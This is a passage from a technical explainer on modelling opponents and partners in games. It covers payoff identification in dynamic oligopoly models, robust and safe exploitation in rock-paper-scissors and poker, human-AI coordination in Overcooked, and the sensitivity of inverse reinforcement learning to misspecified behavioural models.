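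The rival's policy must also change. Suppose one store earns 10 when a rival is absent and nothing when the rival is present, while another earns 5 either way. If the rival is present half the time, both stores earn 5 on average. If the rival is instead present 80% of the time, the first store's average falls to 2 while the second's stays at 5.

A change in the rival's policy and a change in the transition probabilities cannot replace each other. Liu and Lin give an example with two states, two actions for the firm and two for its rival. The firm therefore has eight payoffs, which leaves seven numbers to find if the payoffs are identified up to a constant. Observing the firm under three rival policies gives six independent equations, and observing it under a second set of transition probabilities gives the seventh. Two rival policies would not be enough, because some payoffs depend on what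 the rival does but not on what the firm does, like the bonus a hunter received whenever its partner hunted hare. Such payoffs can influence the firm's choices only through their effect on the value of future states.

With M states and B possible combinations of rivals' actions, the modeller needs at least (MB − 1)/(M − 1) different rival policies, rounded up. For 12 states and five rivals that can each be in or out of the market, B is 32 and the modeller needs 35 policies. If it can assume that the rivals' effects add up, it needs only seven.

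These counts assume that the modeller knows the firm's discount factor. Market data can sometimes provide evidence about that too, if something affects future payoffs but not current ones. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* gives the example of textbooks. The price a textbook will later resell for does not affect how useful the book is now, so students who ignored the future would not respond to that price. Chevalier and Goolsbee found strong evidence that students do look ahead.

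### When the rival hardly varies

Three different rival policies may still reveal very little if they are nearly alike, just as similar environments may reveal little about a single agent. Liu and Lin give the example of a rival whose entry probabilities in three settings are 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502. Suppose again that competition costs a firm 10. If the rival's probability of being present rises from 0.50 to 0.51, the firm's expected profit falls by 0.1, so an error of 0.1 in measuring that fall changes the estimated cost of competition by 10. If the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the same error changes the estimate by only about 0.17.

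Liu and Lin prove that no choice of transition probabilities can avoid this problem. If the rival's policy varies a tenth as much, the modeller needs roughly 100 times as much data for the same precision. If the payoff depends on what two rivals do jointly, the modeller needs about 10,000 times as much.

One study examined how much the records of US airlines from 2016 to 2019 could reveal about American Airlines' payoffs when its rival is Southwest. The data cover 241 routes and 2,204 combinations of route and quarter, but Southwest was active in 95.4% of those combinations. The researchers grouped the data by period and distance to look for differences in Southwest's policy. In three of the five groupings, the differences were no larger than chance would produce. Even real differences might not help reveal American's payoffs, because those payoffs may also differ between groups.

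The main analysis measured payoffs in log odds of being active on a route. On that scale, the 95% confidence interval for the best-measured payoff difference that depended on Southwest was 52.7 units wide, while American's observed behaviour spanned only 8.9 units. Narrowing the interval to 8.9 units would take about 35 times as much information. The data were also consistent with American not caring about Southwest at all.

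## What a wrong model costs and how agents guard against it

A model of a counterpart can be wrong because the modeller has too little data, gave the true hypothesis too little prior weight, or left it out. More data reliably fixes only the first problem.

### Which errors more data can repair

Suppose a counterpart in rock-paper-scissors plays rock in five of the first ten rounds. A counterpart choosing at random would play rock at least that often about 21% of the time, so the modeller may be seeing a pattern that isn't there. If rock still makes up half the moves after 100 rounds, the probability that random play would produce at least that many is below 1 in 1,000.

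Now suppose the counterpart plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each, and the modeller compares this hypothesis with random play. If the modeller gave the true hypothesis a prior of 1 in 10, the two typically become equally likely after about 37 rounds. With a prior of 1 in 1,000, this takes about 117 rounds. More data therefore correct a poor prior if the hypotheses predict different behaviour, which the two explanations in Clifton's ultimatum game do not. Even then, the correction may come too late, as in the prior selection problem, where the loss occurs in the first round.

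If the true hypothesis is missing from its list, the modeller may never notice. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) describes an agent whose task is to choose the same action as its counterpart. Its only hypothesis is that the counterpart alternates between Right and Left, starting with Right. If the counterpart starts with Left instead, the agent chooses the wrong action every time while believing that it is completing the task. Bayes' rule can't correct this belief because there is no other hypothesis to give probability to.

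Leaving out a hypothesis does little harm if the modeller considers a similar one. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) notes that if a counterpart's policy differs only slightly from the model, even a best response to the model does only slightly worse than expected. The danger is a counterpart that behaves very differently from the model, perhaps because it has noticed what the modeller is doing.

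### What it costs to exploit a model

If a counterpart plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, the best reply is to play paper every round. This wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25 per round. But if the counterpart switches to playing only scissors, the modeller loses 1 every round. Playing paper is worthwhile only if the probability of such a switch is below 20%.

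The modeller can limit the risk by playing paper with probability p and otherwise choosing uniformly at random. It then earns 0.25p per round if the model is right and loses p per round if the counterpart switches to scissors, so the possible loss is still four times the possible gain.

It can do better by choosing the mixture more carefully.

| Modeller's policy | Average gain if the model is right | Average loss in the worst case |
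|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random | 0 | 0 |
| Paper with probability 1/3, otherwise uniformly random | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| Rock 1/3 of the time, paper 2/3, never scissors | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| Always paper | 0.25 | 1 |

The third-row policy earns twice as much as the second-row policy for the same risk. It never plays scissors, which loses to the counterpart's favourite move, and sometimes plays rock in case the counterpart switches to scissors.

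*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) introduced a general way to find such policies, called a *restricted Nash response*. The modeller imagines a modified game in which the counterpart must follow the model with probability q and is otherwise free to play as well as it can. Only the counterpart knows which case applies. The modeller then plays its part of a Nash equilibrium of this game.

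In the rock-paper-scissors example, the restricted Nash response is to play at random if q is below 2/3, and always to play paper if q is above 8/9. In between, it is the policy in the third row. Johanson and colleagues prove that no policy with the same or a smaller worst-case loss earns more against the model than a restricted Nash response.

### Restricted responses in poker

Johanson and colleagues tested the method in two-player limit Texas Hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. They built models of seven poker programs, typically from 5 million hands each, and computed a best response and a restricted Nash response to each model. For the restricted responses, they chose q so that the worst-case loss, measured in a simplified version of the game, would be about 100 thousandths of a small bet per hand, compared with 750 for a player who always folds.

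The table shows results for four of the modelled programs, in thousandths of a small bet per hand. Each worst result is the lowest against any of the seven programs or an eighth that plays close to equilibrium.

| Program modelled | Near-equilibrium program's win against it | Best response's win against it | Best response's worst result | Restricted response's win against it | Restricted response's worst result |
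|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 36 | 137 | −231 | 85 | −23 |
| A60 | 93 | 2,170 | −701 | 582 | −45 |
| A80 | 41 | 1,048 | −557 | 293 | −29 |
| S1239 | 70 | 106 | −89 | 111 | −20 |

The best responses won heavily against the programs they were designed for and lost to most of the others. Even A60, a very weak program, beat every best response designed for a different program. The restricted responses gave up most of the best responses' winnings against A60 and A80, the two weakest programs, but still won far more than the near-equilibrium program did and never lost much.

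Even a nearly correct model of an opponent can reduce an agent's winnings. The opponents S1239 and S1399 come from the same method and differ only in how long it ran. Against S1239, the best response to S1399 won 75, while the best response to S1239 itself won 106. Restricted responses won 105 and 111 respectively, so modelling the wrong opponent made little difference.

Johanson and colleagues also built an adaptive player that chose among four restricted responses according to how well each was doing. In 1,000-hand matches against two programs it had no models of, this player won more than the near-equilibrium program did. A similar player that chose among best responses did badly. The restricted responses apparently exploited weaknesses that many poker programs share.

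Whenever the counterpart departs from the model, the method treats it as playing the most damaging policy possible. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* calls this too conservative for a modeller that is fairly confident in its model, and suggests guarding against policies close to the model instead. But that would not protect the modeller from a counterpart that deliberately imitates another type and then changes its behaviour.

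The modeller may also know some parts of the counterpart's policy better than others. Johanson and Bowling, in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, therefore developed a version for inaccurate or incomplete data that can weight the model differently at each decision.

### Risking only what the counterpart has given away

A restricted Nash response accepts some risk from the start. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) showed in *Safe Opponent Exploitation* that in some repeated zero-sum games a modeller can exploit a counterpart without risking an average payoff below the value of the game, the amount that equilibrium play guarantees. They had earlier conjectured that this was impossible, according to Jeary and Turrini (2023) in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*.

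The modeller starts with equilibrium play and keeps a running balance of *gifts*, the expected winnings that the counterpart has given away by its mistakes. After each round, it updates the balance k by

new k = k + u − v,

where u is the modeller's expected payoff from its policy against the action the counterpart took, and v is the value of the game. The modeller may then use any policy whose worst-case loss is at most k. Lucky wins do not count towards k, because u is an average over the modeller's own random choices.

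A modeller that starts this way receives no gifts in ordinary rock-paper-scissors. Every move earns the counterpart 0 on average against uniformly random play, so even a counterpart that always plays rock makes no mistake in this sense. To exploit it, the modeller has to risk a loss without any earlier expected gains to offset it.

Suppose the rules also let the counterpart sit out a round for a fee of 0.50, paid to the modeller. Paying the fee is a mistake, since the counterpart could have averaged 0 by playing. After two fees, the modeller's balance is 1, so it can risk playing paper for certain in the next round. If the counterpart plays scissors, the balance returns to 0 and the modeller goes back to random play. If the counterpart plays rock, the balance rises to 2. The modeller can lose the fees it collected, but on average it cannot end up below 0.

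In poker, the modeller sees only what the counterpart did in the situations that arose. Under the rule, when the modeller sees the counterpart's cards after a hand, it counts the visible mistake and assumes that the counterpart would have played as well as possible everywhere else. Hidden cards make mistakes harder to establish. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) finds that, for a typical simulated poker opponent, public actions alone are enough to certify about three quarters of the value that is safe to exploit, and selectively revealed hands raise this to about 90%.

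The original rule also requires an exact equilibrium, which nobody can compute for the largest poker games. Jeary and Turrini replace the value of the game with the worst-case payoff of the agent's approximate equilibrium. The agent can then exploit mistakes without falling below that payoff, but a worse approximation lowers the payoff it is guaranteed.

In a more recent method, from *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026), the agent counts the counterpart's actions and builds a cautious model from frequencies that clearly differ from equilibrium play. It then computes restricted responses to the model. Before playing a response, it calculates that response's exact worst-case loss in the original game and rejects it if the loss exceeds a fixed budget. This calculation does not use the model, so a wrong model can reduce the agent's winnings but cannot raise its worst-case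 expected loss above the budget.

In Leduc hold'em, a very small poker game, Li and Huang's method had a long-run gain against 24 scripted opponents that was 6.2 times that of an all-or-nothing rule, which waited for enough evidence to justify a full response. Within the main test period, that rule never acted against any of the 12 opponents whose mistakes were small and spread over many decisions. A third agent used the same model as Li and Huang's but simply mixed equilibrium play with a best response. Its worst-case loss was 2.04 chips per hand, compared with 0.15 for theirs. The rock-paper-scissors example shows the same weakness of simple mixing.

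The exact check is feasible only in games small enough to search completely. In a larger version of Leduc, short matches often ended before the agent had enough evidence to confirm any mistakes.

### Partners who do not play as expected

All these guarantees depend on the game being zero-sum. In such a game, an agent that plays its equilibrium policy does at least as well as it expected when its counterpart makes a mistake. When two agents share a payoff, a mistake by one lowers it for both.

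*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with two small games. In the competitive game, the AI picks the branch where it expects a payoff of 3, and the person's mistake gives it 7. In the cooperative game, the AI picks the branch where it expects 8, but the person's mistake leaves both with 1, the worst outcome in the game.

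They tested this in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Each soup earns the team 20 points, and a game lasts 400 time steps. The five kitchens were designed to make coordination difficult, for example by giving the cooks a narrow ring to walk around or by separating them so that neither could make soup alone.

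Some agents trained only with copies of themselves or with a small population of other agents, so they in effect learned to expect partners like themselves. To train another agent, the researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and used half of the data to build a program that imitated human play. The agent then learned to work with this program. The researchers used the other half to build a second such program, which served as a test partner.

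The agents that had trained with each other scored very well together but far worse with the test partner, and they struggled to match a program that merely imitated people. The agent trained with the human model did much better. An agent that had trained with the test partner itself did better still, so errors in the human model also lowered scores.

The researchers then paired the agents with 60 people, each of whom played with one type of agent in all five kitchens. The agent trained with the human model scored highest in three kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two. Overall, it scored significantly higher than both the self-trained agent (p = 0.01) and the population-trained one (p < 0.01). These results exclude 41 games, many of them with people who seemed to be testing the agent instead of cooking. With those games included, the advantage over the self-trained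 agent was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

The self-trained agents had learned habits that people did not share. In one kitchen, they used only the top pot and waited there for a soup while the person filled the bottom one. In the ring-shaped kitchen, they kept walking in one direction and bumped into people until the people gave way. People gradually learned to work around these habits, which probably explains why the gap was smaller with people than with the simulated partner.

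A human model can also be worse than none. A planning program used in place of a trained agent scored higher when it was given its test partner's exact policy, but with the slightly different human model, it and its partner often got stuck in a loop, partly because both always chose their most likely action.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledged that agents trained in a wide enough range of situations might not need human data. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) later explored this idea with CoMeDi, an agent trained to work with partners that follow different conventions. In tests of four agents with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen, only CoMeDi beat the average score of 3.25 that people achieved with an expert human partner (p = 0.045). The study was small and this result comes from one kitchen, so the evidence is modest.

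An agent trained with varied partners can still misjudge a new one if all its training partners wanted the same thing. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and wants to cook tomato soup. An agent trained with a varied pool of partners ignored the person's tomatoes and added onions, which produced a worthless mixture. All the partners in the pool had learned to maximise the official score, so the agent had never met one with this person's preference. The paper proposes adding partners with such preferences to the pool.

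### Small errors in a behavioural model

An agent could instead try to infer its partner's preferences, but that inference depends on assumptions about how the partner acts on them. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) concludes that very mild errors in these assumptions can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

In the earlier warehouse example, suppose the supplier has the profit reward (10 for selling, −4 for restocking) and a discount factor of 0.90, but the modeller assumes 0.91. Under that assumption, one reward function that fits the supplier's behaviour perfectly gives −1,990 for selling, −180 for holding stock, 1,816 for restocking and 0 for waiting. It comes from reshaping the profit reward with a potential of 2,000 for a full warehouse.

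The potential cancels out with a discount factor of 0.91, but with the true factor of 0.90, a full warehouse is worth an extra 0.01 × 2,000 = 20 in every period. An agent that used the true factor to maximise the inferred reward on the supplier's behalf would fill the warehouse and never sell anything.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that if a behavioural model leaves potential shaping undetermined, any error in the discount factor, however small, can make the inferred reward almost unrelated to the true one, at a distance of about 0.5 on the paper's scale. Errors in the transition probabilities can have the same effect if the model leaves redistribution undetermined. Boltzmann rationality leaves both undetermined, so it is vulnerable to both kinds of error.

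These are worst-case results. In the warehouse, a method biased toward small rewards would choose something close to the profit reward and make almost no error. The theorems show that a good fit and a nearly correct discount factor do not guarantee a good answer, but they do not establish how often a method will go badly wrong.

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) examine when a small error in the model of a person leads to only a small error in the inferred reward. They first prove that when actions are continuous, such as steering angles, a person's true policy can be almost identical to the assumed one in every state and still lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. But the proof uses a contrived case in which the person's behaviour differs from the model at exactly the actions that appear in the data.

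Their positive result requires the policies to be *strongly log-concave* in the reward parameters. Roughly, as the reward for one option rises, an action that has become less likely cannot become more likely again. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla, for example, does not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. The expected squared error in the reward parameters is then at most

(2/c) × D,

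where c measures the strength of the log-concavity and D is the average divergence between the person's true policy and the model. Halving the divergence halves the limit on the error. If c = 1 and D = 0.01, the typical error in the parameters is at most √0.02, or about 0.14.

Hong and colleagues also found that small divergences did not cause large errors in their experiments, which used simulated biases and demonstrations from real people. This does not contradict the result about discount factors, because Hong and colleagues assume that the data identify the true reward uniquely, while the warehouse example depends on many reward functions fitting the data equally well. A modeller should therefore establish what its data can identify before it assumes that a small error in the behavioural model is harmless.

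The kind of error matters as well as its size. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares inference that uses the correct type of irrationality with inference that always assumes Boltzmann rationality. The wrong assumption made inference far less accurate than the irrationality itself did. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because a better one is too many steps away for her to consider. A modeller that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the nearby reward is almost as good.

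### Keeping other hypotheses alive

One safeguard is a broad prior. Spreading the prior over 1,000 hypotheses instead of 10 gives each one a hundredth of the weight, which delays recognition of the true hypothesis by about 80 rounds in the rock-paper-scissors example. That delay matters little in a long game, but a negotiation with ten bids is too short for it. A broad prior can also require too much computation, as with the 35 trillion hypotheses for a ten-issue contract.

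No list of models covers every possible behaviour, so a modeller can keep a reserve hypothesis for behaviour it has not thought of. Suppose it gives 95% to the model of the rock player and 5% to a reserve hypothesis that predicts all three moves equally. The counterpart follows the model for 100 rounds, and the modeller earns 25 points by always playing paper. The counterpart then switches to playing only scissors. The first 100 rounds have made the reserve hypothesis so unlikely that it overtakes the model only after 31 rounds of scissors. If the modeller keeps playing paper until then, it loses 31 points and ends up 6 behind.

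A restricted Nash response avoids this problem by keeping a fixed weight on the possibility that the counterpart is free to choose whatever strategy hurts the modeller most. If the modeller had played rock a third of the time and paper otherwise, it would have earned about 17 in the first 100 rounds and lost about 10 in the next 31. It would have finished about 6 ahead, but earned a third less while the model was right.

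### Testing a model against observed play

Bayes' rule only compares hypotheses with each other, so *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2019) develops a test for a single hypothesis. The modeller uses the hypothesis to simulate what the counterpart might have done at each point in the interaction, then scores the real and simulated actions by how well they fit the hypothesis. If the real actions score very differently from the simulated ones, the modeller rejects the hypothesis.

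In simulations with counterparts that followed random sequences of action probabilities, the test was often close to 100% accurate, even with 20 possible actions. But it failed to reject wrong hypotheses when its only score compared overall action frequencies, because any two such counterparts have similar frequencies in the long run. Adding other scores largely solved the problem.

The test was much less reliable when counterparts adapted their behaviour to the modeller's. It usually accepted correct hypotheses but often failed to reject wrong ones, because the modeller's actions never led to the situations where the hypothesis was wrong. A buyer that always opens with a low bid cannot test its beliefs about how the seller would respond to a generous one. Accuracy improved considerably when the modeller acted at random, but random actions can lead to poor outcomes, and the test still missed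 many wrong hypotheses about counterparts controlled by neural networks.

Testing can detect a sudden change far sooner than the reserve hypothesis did. Under the model of the rock player, four scissors in a row have a probability of 1 in 256. A modeller that abandoned the model after such a run would lose only 4 after the switch. But a counterpart that followed the model would produce about three such runs in 1,000 rounds, and each would make the modeller abandon a correct model. Li and Huang use intervals that keep the probability of any false alarm during a whole match to at most 5%, but this means waiting longer for evidence.

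Albrecht and Ramamoorthy suggest that a modeller that rejects its model either construct a new hypothesis or fall back on a *maximin* policy, which makes the worst possible outcome as good as it can be. In poker, near-equilibrium play is such a fallback, but it can win far less than the best response. Against A60, it won 93 per hand, while the best response won 2,170.

In the earlier price negotiation, the buyer's safe choice was to offer 80, which earned 3.6 less on average than offering 70 under the second set of priors. Offering 80 is safe only if no seller has a minimum above 80. If the buyer doesn't know an upper limit on the seller's minimum, it can guarantee itself only its reservation value.
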